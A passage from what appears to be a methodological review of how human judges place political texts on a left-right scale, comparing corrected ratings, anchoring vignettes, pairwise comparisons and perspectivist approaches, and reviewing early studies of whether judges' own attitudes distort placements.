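But requiring positions to average zero gives the corrected scores the same defect as Bradley–Terry scores, because five socialist sentences would again spread out on both sides of zero. The correction keeps the distances between items but discards the zero point. An analyst can restore one by assuming that judges' shifts cancel out on average, or by fixing the positions of known items. Hare, Armstrong and colleagues (2014), in *Using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens’ Ideological Preferences and Perceptions*, held one liberal item close to −1 and one conservative item close to +1, so that zero lay roughly midway between them.

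The method assumes that each judge stretches the scale evenly, but a judge may spread out left-wing texts and bunch right-wing ones. Aldrich and McKelvey themselves doubted their assumption that errors are equally large for every voter and candidate, since some voters perceive less accurately and some candidates are vaguer. They also doubted that errors are independent, because a voter who changes their mind about one candidate may move a similar candidate too. Unequal errors may do little harm to the items' estimated positions. In a test by Palfrey and Poole, the method still recovered candidates' positions well when errors varied from candidate to candidate, although it pulled voters' own positions towards the mean.

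The original method also excluded anyone who had left an item unrated, which would rule out most annotation projects, where each judge sees only part of the collection. The version by Hare and colleagues allows missing ratings as long as each respondent has rated at least three items. With only two items, some shift and stretch will always fit perfectly, so the data can't separate error from scale use. They applied it to a 2010 survey in which respondents placed candidates from their own state along with Barack Obama, the two main parties and the Tea Party. Those four common items linked the states. Respondents in Vermont, for instance, tended to place everything further right than respondents in South Dakota. An annotation project can link its judges in the same way by having them all rate a few common texts.

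The correction made little difference for senators and Senate candidates, whose corrected positions were close to plain averages of the raw placements. The corrected positions correlated well with their voting records even within a party, at 0.75 among Democrats and 0.69 among Republicans. The plain averages correlated slightly less well.

The correction mattered far more for respondents' own positions. In the raw data from 2012, self-placements peaked at the centre. After correction, 44% of respondents were more extreme than Obama or Mitt Romney. Many people had called themselves moderate while also placing their preferred candidate in the middle. These estimates are uncertain, since each one involves dividing by a stretch that may be close to zero. The contrast still makes sense. Many people rated each senator, so their shifts could partly cancel, but each self-placement came from one person.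 In this respect, a text rated by two or three annotators is more like a self-placement than a senator.

*Estimating Latent Traits from Expert Surveys* used simulations to compare simple averages with statistical models that correct for differences in experts' reliability and scale use. The models did better when those differences were large, but about the same as averages when they were small.

### Anchoring vignettes

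Aldrich and McKelvey's method relies on whatever items people happened to rate. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) wrote items specifically to measure scale use. They asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, with five answers from "No say at all" to "Unlimited say". Respondents then answered the same question about invented people described in short *anchoring vignettes*. All of these people lacked clean drinking water. They ranged from Alison, who backed an opposition candidate who was about to win on the issue, to Moses, who could not vote and suffered in silence.

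Moses has the same amount of say whoever reads about him. If two respondents give him different scores, King and colleagues attribute the difference to scale use and random error, and adjust the self-assessments accordingly. In the simplest version, with two vignettes and no error, a respondent's corrected position is

(own rating − rating of vignette 1) / (rating of vignette 2 − rating of vignette 1)

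which puts the two vignettes at 0 and 1. The same arithmetic works for texts. Suppose Nadia and Tom each rate two anchor sentences and one new sentence.

| Sentence | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor: nationalise the banks | 20 | 40 |
| Anchor: cut fuel duty | 70 | 65 |
| New sentence | 30 | 45 |
| New sentence, corrected | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Nadia and Tom differ by 15 points on the new sentence, but both place it a fifth of the way from the first anchor to the second. If the designers add an anchor they have agreed to treat as neutral, they also get a zero point.

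King and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't need a linear scale. It records only where the rating falls relative to the anchors. Three anchors give seven categories: below the lowest anchor, level with it, between it and the next, and so on. This version discards distances, and it loses information whenever a judge gives two anchors the same rating or reverses their order.

King and colleagues tried this version on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans, who had recently voted a ruling party out of office. But about 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a fictional person described in the survey, and after the correction the Mexicans came out as having more say.

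One of the method's two assumptions is *response consistency*, which means that a person uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the thing being measured. It fails if people apply a stricter standard to themselves than to a vignette character such as Moses. The assumption is easier to satisfy with annotators, who rate texts in both cases, provided the anchor texts read like the rest of the collection. If they don't, a judge might be stricter with a sentence from a real party than with one a researcher made up.

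*Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives a vignette at the same position on the same dimension, apart from random error. This is harder to achieve for left and right. Suppose Tom thinks that cutting fuel duty mostly helps poorer drivers, so he rates that anchor 50 instead of 65. The corrected position of the new sentence becomes (45 − 40)/(50 − 40), or 0.5, although he has not changed his mind about it. The correction treats a definitional disagreement about one anchor as a difference in scale use, which also distorts all of Tom's other corrected ratings. Anchors therefore have to be sentences whose place on the scale nobody disputes, and a sentence that combines tighter borders with a higher minimum wage would be a poor choice.

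Annotators could also skip the ratings and compare each text with the anchors directly. King and colleagues similarly asked respondents to pick the vignette closest to their own situation. This worked less well, partly because people had trouble remembering and assessing all the vignettes at once. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* reports that merging a vignette and a self-assessment into a single direct comparison made answers inconsistent and less informative. This is some evidence for collecting ratings separately and comparing them afterwards, although comparing yourself with an invented person is a different task from comparing two sentences.

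Researchers have used vignettes to check how much experts differ in their use of the left–right scale. *Anchoring the Experts*, which used them in a 2010 survey on the positions of European parties, found limited evidence of differences between countries. *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* extended the test to Latin America, Australia, Israel, Canada and the United States, and found differences that were statistically significant but small. Professional scholars of party politics evidently use the scale in fairly similar ways when they rate whole parties on economic policy, but online workers may differ more when they rate single tweets, often without a definition of left and right.

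### Changing the rating task

Anchors can also help while the judge is still rating. In *Goldilocks*, Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021) placed example items along a slider at their agreed positions. The judge moves one handle up from the bottom until the next example no longer seems clearly lower than the new item, and another down from the top until the next example no longer seems clearly higher. These comparisons produce a range on an absolute scale.

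To test the effect of the examples alone, Chen and colleagues had ten workers rate each item by placing a single point on a slider. The slider was marked either with seven examples or with words or numbers. Workers rated online comments for toxicity, photographs of food for how filling it looked, and portraits for age. Chen and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard error of the ten ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

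| Task | Words or numbers | Examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.073 | 0.064 | −13% |
| How filling the food is | 0.064 | 0.055 | −13% |
| Age | 0.028 | 0.044 | +61% |

Examples reduced agreement about age, probably because they replaced a scale people already share, years, with a row of faces. Chen and colleagues concluded that examples help when people lack a shared scale, and that designers should add them to the verbal labels rather than replace the labels. Left and right resemble toxicity more than age in this respect, but the study included no political texts. The improvement for toxicity was also modest. With ten workers, a standard error of 0.064 means that single ratings of the same comment still had a standard deviation of about 20 points out of 100, down from about 23.

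The ranges may be more useful for political text because they separate vagueness from disagreement. If a sentence is vague, each judge should give it a wide range. If judges disagree about a sentence that each finds clear, they should give narrow ranges in different places. An ordinary slider produces scattered points in both cases. In the experiment, the width of the ranges was almost unrelated to how much workers disagreed on the ordinary slider.

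Chen and colleagues also used the ranges to predict how other workers would answer when comparing two items directly, with the option of calling them indistinguishable. The ranges matched those answers slightly better than single ratings did, but took much longer to collect. Workers spent a median of 593 seconds, including training, giving ranges for ten comments, compared with 238 seconds for ordinary ratings and 502 seconds for comparing all 45 pairs.

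*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) describes a dataset in which three annotators rated 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Subjectivity is related to political slant but distinct from it. On 250 of the texts, the annotators' ratings were almost unrelated at first. The article's text gives correlations from 0.089 to 0.237, while its table gives −0.089, −0.237 and 0.148. Four months later, two of the annotators rated the same 250 texts again, and the correlation between their ratings rose to 0.678.

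The rise doesn't show much about how to improve ratings, because Gailit and colleagues hadn't changed the task. The annotators used the same scale, without anchors or comparisons. But the texts were selected differently. Of the 250, 220 were chosen because one annotator's rating had differed by more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Choosing texts that annotators disagreed on guarantees a low initial correlation. Where the disagreement came from a passing error, such as a careless reading, the error was unlikely to recur, so agreement would have risen anyway. In the first round, the two returning annotators' ratings had correlated at 0.627 across all 1,000 texts, and their second ratings of the disputed texts correlated at about the same level.

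The third annotator, who had rated 625 of the 1,000 texts exactly 0 or 100, did not return. Gailit and colleagues later recruited a fourth, whose ratings of the disputed texts correlated at only 0.42 and 0.40 with the two returning annotators' new ratings. The returning annotators had therefore come to agree with each other more than with the newcomer.

The dataset shows how unstable single ratings can be. When the returning annotators rated the 250 texts again, their second ratings correlated with their first at only 0.58 and 0.42. One of them suspected that a run of subjective texts had made the following ones seem more objective. Psychologists found the same kind of context effect in judgments of tones and lines. Correcting each judge's ratings by a fixed shift and stretch can't remove this effect, but averaging across judges can at least partly remove it if each judge sees the texts in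 a different random order.

### Averaging over judges

If errors and shifts differ at random from judge to judge, a project can reduce their effect by averaging more ratings. Benoit and colleagues' study of British manifestos is the best-known political example. Party positions built from experts' sentence scores matched independent expert surveys well, and online workers' scores gave similar positions.

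Their design averaged the scores twice, first over the judges of each sentence and then over all the sentences in a manifesto. Misreading one sentence among hundreds hardly changes a party's estimated position. A developer who needs a reference label for each sentence gets only the first averaging and can't expect the same accuracy.

In *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough*, Saleth, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) had 252 people rate short excerpts from German parliamentary speeches on how far each relied on evidence and how far on intuition. The excerpts were 10 to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.14 for evidence and 0.16 for intuition, and averaging raised these figures to 0.62 and 0.65. The Spearman–Brown formula implies that this rise took about ten raters per passage, and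 that reaching 0.90 for evidence would take about 55. The averages were thus reliable enough for studying trends over thousands of speeches, which is how Saleth and colleagues use such scores, but not for treating each passage's label as correct.

Low agreement isn't inherent in the rating format. Han and colleagues had ten people rate each of 100 product reviews on a slider, and reliability was 0.74 for single ratings and 0.96 for averages. They recommended the slider over an iterated form of best–worst choice, which ranked the reviews well but cost too much for large collections. Readers evidently find it easier to tell how much someone liked a product than how far a politician relies on intuition, and switching to comparisons would not make the question about intuition clearer.

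### When ratings need fewer judgements

With a fixed budget, the choice between ratings and comparisons depends on the ratio of their noise levels. Shah and colleagues found that comparisons were less noisy but also less informative, and worked out the smallest error that each method can guarantee. For both methods, the expected squared error is proportional to the variance of the noise and inversely proportional to the number of judgements. A larger budget therefore reduces both errors by the same proportion and doesn't change which method is better.

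A simple calculation gives a sense of the threshold. Suppose a project spreads n judgements evenly over d texts that stand close together, where d is large. Let v_r be the variance of the noise in a rating. Each text receives n/d ratings, so the estimated distance between two texts has a variance of

2 · v_r · d/n

Now suppose the project collects n comparisons instead, spread evenly over all pairs, and let v_c be the variance of the error in each of the two impressions that a judge compares. If judges reported the size of each difference, the variance would be 2 · v_c · d/n, and the two methods would be equally good at the same noise level. Because judges report only which text is further right, the variance is larger by a factor of π/2, or about 1.57:

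π · v_c · d/n

Comparisons are therefore better only if v_c is less than 2/π (about 64%) of v_r. The condition is stricter for texts that are further apart, because nearly everyone gives the same answer and each additional comparison adds little information.

When judges see different texts, differences in how they use the scale add noise to ratings, so correcting for them is important. Suppose a judge's impressions are equally accurate in both tasks, with an error variance of 1, and scale use adds another 1 to the ratings. Then v_r is 2 and comparisons do better, since 1 is less than 64% of 2. If anchors or a statistical correction remove half of the variance from scale use, v_r falls to 1.5 and ratings do better. Ratings do better whenever the remaining variance from scale use is less than 57% of the error variance in judges' impressions.

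This assumes that a rating and a comparison take the same amount of time. In Chen and colleagues' toxicity task, workers took about 24 seconds per rating and 11 seconds per comparison, including training. At those speeds, workers can make about two comparisons in the time it takes to make one rating, so comparisons would be the better choice even if their errors were somewhat larger. However, the workers were comparing one comment with a list of others, so they didn't have to read two new texts each time. The time saved would probably be smaller with longer texts or randomly drawn pairs. Researchers who need to know which texts are neutral also can't learn this from additional comparisons.

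## The case that the disagreement is real: judges differ about what left and right mean

Comparison and corrected ratings are both based on the assumption that each text has one position, the same for every judge. Supporters of a third view reject this assumption because they think judges often disagree about what "left" and "right" mean, which no response format can change. If one reader thinks first of the economy and another of immigration, the difference between their answers is information about the readers and the concept, and a method that hid it would lose that information.

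### Perspectivism

Annotation researchers call this view *perspectivism*. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, contrast it with the usual practice of keeping the majority's label for each item and discarding the rest as noise. A weak perspectivist collects labels from many judges but reduces them to one per item, for instance by giving reliable judges more weight. A strong perspectivist keeps all the labels when training and testing a model. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) says such models aim to predict individual judges' labels, or the distribution of labels, instead of a single correct answer.

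Basile and colleagues place judgements on a spectrum from subjective to objective, and think that no real judgement reaches either end. Even medical diagnosis can fall well short of the objective end. In one study of ovarian cancer slides, the kappa for grading was only 0.25. Basile and colleagues don't claim that all answers are equally good, but they want to keep minority labels, partly because disagreement helps identify borderline cases and partly because a majority vote can make the largest group's opinion look like objective advice.

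*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026), a political science study of how Americans judge political images, separates disagreement that a better design could remove from disagreement that it couldn't. The first kind comes from overlapping categories, incomplete material, poor task design and unreliable annotators. The second follows people's social position, such as their party or race. Sirotkina treats the boundary as a continuum and expects many items to provoke both kinds. For factual tasks, such as coding the status of a bill, she recommends a single label, because modelling the full spread of labels might treat noise as differences in perspective. For evaluative tasks, such as judging tone, she recommends keeping the spread, because a single label favours whichever group dominates the panel. Left–right placement involves both kinds of task. Whether a sentence calls for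 public ownership of the railways is close to a matter of fact, but annotators have to judge how far left that puts it.

Some evidence for perspectivism comes from *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), which applies the approach to the moral classification of texts. It reports that models of individual annotators predict about as well as models trained on majority labels, and sometimes better. Individual labels must therefore contain regular patterns. But if Sam rates everything 20 points higher than Ruth, a model could learn that pattern even if the two had identical ideas of left and right. *Learning Moral Diversity* also reports that the gains often come from learning each annotator's behaviour, not from patterns that demographic groups share. That behaviour could reflect either personal scale use or personal definitions. Basile and colleagues themselves list separating subjectivity from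 error as an open problem.

van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, looked for the point at which political texts begin to divide their readers. They showed sentences on four issues to 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States, in either an explicit or a vague version. One explicit American sentence reported Republicans as saying that immigration "should be made more difficult", and its vague counterpart had them saying that many immigrants were crossing the border. Participants then said whether the party was in favour, against or taking no stance. They nearly always read the explicit sentences as the researchers intended. The vague ones contained no stance in the strict linguistic sense, but about 85% of participants found one when the sentence named the party, and about 80% when an X replaced the name.

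Van der Velden and colleagues argue that some of those answers, which a strict coder would count as errors, are *valid disagreement*. This arises when a text supports more than one reasonable reading and readers fill the gaps from what they know. The researchers also warn that judges may agree only because they are like-minded. But the study's participants were filling in missing information and did not have to decide what counts as left or right. Judges can disagree about that even when a text is explicit.

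### Two dimensions on one scale

Suppose statement X calls for nationalising the banks and closing the borders, and statement Y calls for somewhat lower business taxes and somewhat easier immigration. Anna and Ben agree on how left-wing or right-wing each statement is on economics and on social questions. But Anna weights economics at 0.8 and social questions at 0.2, and Ben does the reverse.

| Statement | Economics | Social questions | Anna's overall position | Ben's overall position |
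|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −2 | +2 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| Y | +1 | −1 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

Anna's position for X, for example, is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = −1.2. She calls Y further right, and Ben calls X further right. Neither has misread anything, and asking them to compare the texts instead of rating them wouldn't remove the disagreement, because it doesn't come from how they use the rating scale. Judges with much closer priorities can disagree in the same way. Anyone who gives economics a weight above 0.5 agrees with Anna, so two judges with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would also give opposite answers.

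On a panel split evenly between Annas and Bens, each statement wins half the comparisons, so the odds are 1 to 1 and the Bradley–Terry gap is ln 1, or 0. Two texts that nobody could tell apart would also get a gap of 0, but every judge on this panel sees a difference of 1.8 points. If Annas outnumber Bens three to one, Y scores 1.10 to the right of X, and the reverse ratio puts X 1.10 to the right of Y, so the score depends on whom the project recruited. This is why Thurstone warned against pooling judges who fall into camps.

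Average ratings do no better, since X and Y both average 0 on the evenly split panel. The individual ratings do show the disagreement, because half the panel rates X at −1.2 and the other half at +1.2, whereas everyone would rate a neutral text near 0. But a correction for scale use could hide it. Ben's two ratings are Anna's with the signs reversed, so if X and Y were the only texts, Aldrich and McKelvey's method would treat Ben as using the scale backwards and report perfect agreement. A third text that was right-wing on both dimensions would reveal the mistake, because Anna and Ben would both place it on the right.

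Asking each judge to compare the same pair several times is another way to tell a split panel from a real tie. If X and Y were tied, each judge would waver between them, whereas Anna and Ben would each give the same answer every time. A project that samples its pairs and asks about each one only once can't make this check.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues, who recommend comparison, treat the average perception in the population as the correct answer and assume that perceptions cluster around a single peak. They compare this to American obscenity law, where the Supreme Court decided in 1957 to rely on the judgement of an "average person". On their approach the average defines the concept, so it cannot be wrong. This works reasonably well when most people are near the average, but not when a panel is split between two meanings of left and right and no judge is near it.

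### Circular judgements

A single judge can also give answers that no left-right ordering can fit. In a *circular triad*, the judge calls A further right than B, B further right than C, and C further right than A. This can happen when the judge switches criteria between pairs. Suppose A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2 on economics and 2, 1 and 0 on social questions, where higher scores are further right. A judge who uses economics only when the economic gap is larger than one point, and social questions otherwise, will put A to the right of B and B to the right of C on social grounds, but C to the right of A on economic grounds.

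Guessing produces circular triads too. As Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, point out, three comparisons have eight possible sets of answers, and two of the eight are circular. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair will therefore make a quarter of all triads circular on average. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith built a test on this fact in 1940. It requires one judge to compare all pairs of n items without ties. If a is the number of comparisons that an item wins, the number of circular triads is

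d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of a(a − 1)/2 over all items

The first term counts every triad. The second counts the triads in which one item beats the other two, which are all the triads that aren't circular. The *coefficient of consistency* is 1 minus the ratio of d to its largest possible value, which is n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number of items and n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number. It is 1 if there are no circular triads and 0 if there are as many as possible.

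Software documentation from the University of Tübingen reproduces an example from Kendall and Babington Smith, in which a dog chooses between six foods. The dog took meat over biscuit, biscuit over apple, and apple over meat. The six foods won 4, 2, 4, 1, 2 and 2 comparisons, so d, the number of circular triads, is 20 − 15, or 5. The maximum is 8, and the coefficient is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. Random choices would also give five circular triads on average, so there is no evidence that the dog had an order of preference. With nine items, a judge can produce up to 13 circular triads, out of a possible 30, and still be significantly more consistent than chance at the 5% level.

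Iida, in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, repeats Kendall and Babington Smith's explanations for a high count: some items may be too close for the judge to tell apart, the property "may not be a linear variate at all", or several causes may combine. Researchers running taste tests assume that the items have an order and use the count to decide whether the taster is competent, whereas Iida assumes that the judge is competent and uses the count to decide whether the items have an order. An annotation project can't safely assume either that its judges are competent or that its texts have an order.

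Maas and colleagues regard a cycle as more likely to be genuine if the judge repeatedly makes the same choices, and their procedure for turning choices into a ranking stops if it meets such a cycle. Johanson and Gips (1993), in *Paired Comparison Intransitivity*, studied which people produce circular triads. They had 203 American school principals compare nine qualities of applicants for teaching jobs, in all 36 pairs. The principals averaged 3.85 circular triads, compared with the 21 expected from random choices. But the 50 who thought applicants' grades should count for more than they currently did averaged 5.34, compared with 3.42 for the others. These 50 still mostly chose personal qualities over academic ones, and Johanson and Gips concluded that this group found the choice harder. A simple ranking would have hidden the conflict. The difference is about two triads out of 84, so it is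 only modest support for reading circularity as a sign of competing criteria.

Cycles may also be rarer than psychologists once believed. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalysed data from Amos Tversky's 1969 paper on circular preferences and more than 20 other studies, and argued that unambiguous evidence of cycles was lacking. Those studies concerned what people or animals prefer, and judgements of ideology might differ.

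The more serious limitation for the dispute about left and right is that Kendall's test can detect a judge who switches between dimensions, but not two judges who have settled on different ones. Anna and Ben each use fixed weights, which give every text a single number, and comparisons based on those numbers can't form a circle. Both would get a perfect coefficient of 1 while disagreeing about X and Y.

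Pooled votes can form a cycle even when each judge ranks the texts consistently. Suppose three judges rank texts A, B and C from right to left. One goes by economics and ranks them A, B, C; another goes by social questions and ranks them B, C, A; and the third goes by foreign policy and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three put A to the right of B, two put B to the right of C, and two put C to the right of A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three texts the same score, although every judge sees a clear order.

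### Items, annotators or task

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, investigated whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the annotators or the task. They used 720 chatbot conversations, each with two possible replies, of the kind that developers use to train language models on human preferences. Thirty-three computer science students did two tasks at different times. In one, they rated single replies from 1 to 5. In the other, they either chose the better of two replies and said whether it was a little or much better, or declared no preference. The same two students judged each conversation in both tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so the students were in much the same position as judges who place tweets without a definition of left and right.

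Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings, which score one reply, and 0.43 for the comparisons, which score the difference between two, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Dsouza and Kovatchev also turned each student's pair of ratings into a preference. Kappa was 0.38 for these derived preferences and 0.40 for the direct choices. Deriving a preference cancels a student's shift and stretch, so it isn't surprising that the two figures are close. More importantly, both are low. Students still disagreed a lot after the differences between their personal scales were removed, as the third view predicts, though some of the disagreement may have been carelessness.

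The two students disagreed on mostly different items in the two tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the students were at least three points apart. The overlap between the items that were ambiguous as ratings and those that were ambiguous as comparisons was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sizes of the disagreements in the two tasks correlated at 0.2. They concluded that the difficulty comes more from the task than from the items. If they are right, this counts against a simple version of the third view, in which a text that mixes left and right should divide the same two judges in either format.

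But two answers per item are weak evidence that it is ambiguous, and the students never repeated a task in the same format. Two rounds of ratings might have flagged different items too. The students' preferences in one format correlated with their preferences in the other at 0.55, and Gailit and colleagues' annotators were about as inconsistent when they repeated the same rating task. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain much of the apparent effect of format.

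The study shows less about annotators, because Dsouza and Kovatchev varied them by replacing people with language models. The models, which had at most 8 billion parameters, mostly agreed with one another more than the students did, and the items they disagreed about were almost entirely different from those the students disagreed about. These results don't show whether the students had different ideas of quality.

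### Definitions and separate scales

Researchers who want a single label can respond by telling the judges what to judge. If a project asks about economics and social questions separately, Anna and Ben both put Y further right on economics and X further right on social questions, so they no longer disagree. A researcher who still needs one number can combine the two scales with published weights. With equal weights, X and Y both score 0, which is a real tie under the stated definition. A judge who uses other weights has made an error, which more judges or better training can reduce.

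There is less evidence than one might expect that judges differ about what left and right mean. In *Political Ideology and Polarization of Policy Positions* (2021), trained annotators labelled paragraphs from 135 news articles on separate dimensions. Before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for foreign policy, 0.44 for economic policy and 0.39 for social policy, so separate scales don't guarantee agreement. The social dimension may be too broad, since a judge can be thinking of abortion, policing or immigration. Testing whether separating the dimensions improved agreement would require ratings of the same paragraphs on a single left–right scale.

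Detailed instructions don't guarantee agreement either. For *PopBERT. Detecting populism and its host ideologies in the German Bundestag* (2023), five political science students coded sentences from parliamentary speeches after extensive training. Under their codebook, for example, a sentence counted as left-wing if it described the people in terms of class, and as right-wing if it excluded non-native groups. The agreement coefficients were still only 0.355 for left-wing and 0.364 for right-wing ideology, although raw agreement was 84.5% and 91.6%. The students coded ideology only in sentences they also considered populist, so any disagreement about populism carried over into the ideology labels, and the results aren't a clean test of the definitions.

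Van der Velden and colleagues found much better agreement on explicit sentences, but they changed the texts, not the instructions. Narimanzadeh and colleagues expect clear rules to reduce but not eliminate differences in how judges weight a text's features, because a text has far more features than any codebook can cover and people may fail to set a bias aside even when told to. A direct test would give the same texts to two randomly chosen groups of judges, one with a definition of left and right and one without, and have each judge answer some items twice. If definitions work as their supporters hope, fewer judges in the group with a definition should give the same minority answer both times.

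Even an effective definition suits only some projects. Van der Velden and colleagues recommend a definition, with thorough training, for research on the people who produce texts, such as comparing bias between news outlets. They advise against it for research on how audiences understand political messages. A voter who reads a statement as right-wing may vote accordingly, whatever weights the researcher has chosen.

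## Whether judges' own politics distort ratings more than comparisons

Judges who share a definition of left and right may still place the same text differently because of their own politics. A centrist manifesto may look right-wing to a socialist and left-wing to a conservative. Comparison removes this difference as long as both judges keep the texts in the same order. But suppose the socialist's politics affect only the centrist manifesto, moving it from 45 to 65, to the right of a mildly conservative one at 60. The two judges then disagree about the order of that pair whether they rate or compare.

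Psychologists began testing the effect of judges' opinions around 1930, and many of their experiments used statements about race in the United States. Thurstone had insisted that judges' opinions should have no effect. In *The Measurement of Opinion*, he warned that if anyone's opinion could change a statement's scale value, researchers would have no common scale for comparing two groups.

### Hinckley's sorting experiment

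Hinckley (1932), in *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale*, tested whether Thurstone's method met this requirement. He collected opinions about the social position of Black Americans from books, students and professors, and reduced them to 114 clear statements. Then 850 students, 600 of them white and 250 Black, gave each statement an absolute rating by sorting it into one of eleven piles, from statements that gave Black people the lowest social position to those that gave them the highest. Before sorting, the students ticked which of six other statements came closest to their own view. Hinckley used these answers to separate white students hostile to Black people from sympathetic ones, and set the neutral ones aside. A statement's scale value for each group was the median pile in which that group placed it.

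The scale values from the two white groups correlated at 0.980, and those from the hostile white students and the Black students at 0.935. Hinckley chose 32 statements for the final scale, and the two white groups put them in the same order with one exception. Across all 114 statements, the hostile group placed statements an average of 0.27 of a pile higher (more favourable to Black people) than the sympathetic group did. For the chosen 32, the gap was 0.17. Hinckley thought this could be chance, because it was only one and a half times the probable error of a single scale value. That test is lenient because an average over 32 statements normally varies less than a single value. He concluded that judges' own attitudes do not affect a carefully built scale.

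Hinckley had described the requirement in terms of pairs. He wrote that if about 85% of people hostile to the church call one statement less antagonistic than another, about 85% of people friendly to it should do the same. But he collected no comparisons and instead inferred agreement about pairs from the piles.

Hinckley also left out every student who had put 30 or more statements in one pile. The statements covered the whole range fairly evenly, so he took such bunching as a sign of carelessness. He had noticed it in some white students, but especially in Black students. At one Black college, about half the class refused to take part because they resented the study. He found that the other half sorted much like students elsewhere, and took this as evidence that emotion had no effect. However, the students who refused may have had the strongest feelings.

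### Bunching as a sign of commitment

Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif objected in 1952 that the exclusion rule could have removed the judges most likely to show an effect. They expected strong views to make people bunch statements together. A committed person accepts few statements as on their own side and lumps many of the others together as objectionable. In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, Sherif compares this to the partisan's attitude that "those who are not definitely for us are against us".

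Hovland and Sherif gave Hinckley's 114 statements to 300 students, about a third of them Black. The students sorted the statements in two sessions about two weeks apart, using eleven piles in one and as many or as few as they liked in the other. Those with strong views placed many statements at the two ends of the scale, especially the end opposite their own position. The statements that shifted were mainly the neutral ones, so a student strongly in favour of equality would tend to place a middle-of-the-road statement among the hostile ones. Students with moderate views spread the statements more evenly.

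Sherif considers carelessness an extremely unlikely explanation, because the students who bunched statements in the eleven-pile session were the ones who used only three or four piles when they could choose the number. They also hadn't known that there would be a second session. But a student in a hurry might take the same shortcut twice, so this consistency is weaker evidence against carelessness than the direction of the bunching. Carelessness wouldn't explain why the largest pile formed at the end opposite the student's own position.

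### What a high correlation can hide

Hinckley's correlations don't settle the dispute, because a correlation can stay high even when judges shift the middle of the scale. For example, if one group of judges places eleven statements in piles 1 to 11, and a second group, strongly committed to the position at the top of the scale, places the middle statements lower, the two sets of ratings can still correlate highly.

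| Statement | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Committed group | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The two rows correlate at 0.97, yet statement F, neutral for the moderate group, is two piles lower for the committed group. The correlation remains high because both groups agree about the statements near the ends, which contribute most to it. A researcher who used the committed group's values to find the neutral point would place it between G and H instead of at F. But both groups put all eleven statements in the same order, so they would agree on all 55 comparisons.

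Hinckley's figures for the two white groups show no sign of this pattern. The differences between their scale values had a standard deviation of 0.55 of a pile and didn't depend on where a statement stood on the scale. His summary gives only correlations for the Black students. If their scale values were as spread out as those of the white groups, a correlation of 0.935 implies differences with a standard deviation of about one pile, not counting any shift that affected all the statements equally. These figures cover only the students who remained after the exclusions.

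### Self-chosen piles

LaFave and Sherif (1968), in *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure*, repeated the free sorting with 317 students and 25 descriptions of people's views on racial segregation. One described a person who wanted integration "to proceed at a reasonable pace". The students sorted the descriptions into as many piles as they wanted, from very integrationist to very segregationist, and then marked which piles they found acceptable or objectionable. LaFave and Sherif expected the strongest commitment from 95 students at a Black university in a city with segregated schools, less from 78 members of a fraternity known for its southern traditions, and the least from 144 white students in ordinary classes.

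| | Black students | Fraternity members | Other white students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used five or more piles | 7% | 23% | 36% |
| Left at least one pile unmarked, as neither acceptable nor objectionable | 29.5% | 30.7% | 41.7% |

More than 87% of the Black students and 59% of the fraternity members found more descriptions objectionable than acceptable. The other white students more often accepted at least as many descriptions as they rejected.

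The fraternity members matter to the argument because Hovland and Sherif had not recruited a group for its anti-Black views. A critic could have attributed the Black students' small number of piles to differences in education. That explanation is harder to maintain because white students at the opposite political extreme also used fewer piles than ordinary white students, although the fraternity members' views varied a good deal.

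The evidence on displacement is less convincing. LaFave and Sherif converted each student's piles to a common scale with the formula

value = 100 · (pile number) / (number of piles + 1)

so the second of three piles counts as 50 and the second of five as 33. They then found that the values of moderate descriptions, with one exception, were more widely scattered than those of extreme ones. They had predicted scatter that depended on the students' attitudes, but scatter alone doesn't show which students moved a description or in which direction. The formula could also produce some of it. A student who makes only two piles has to give a moderate description 33 or 67, since no value in between is available. The experiment therefore supports the claim that committed people use fewer categories much better than it supports the claim that they push moderate statements away from themselves.

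### Ranges and labels

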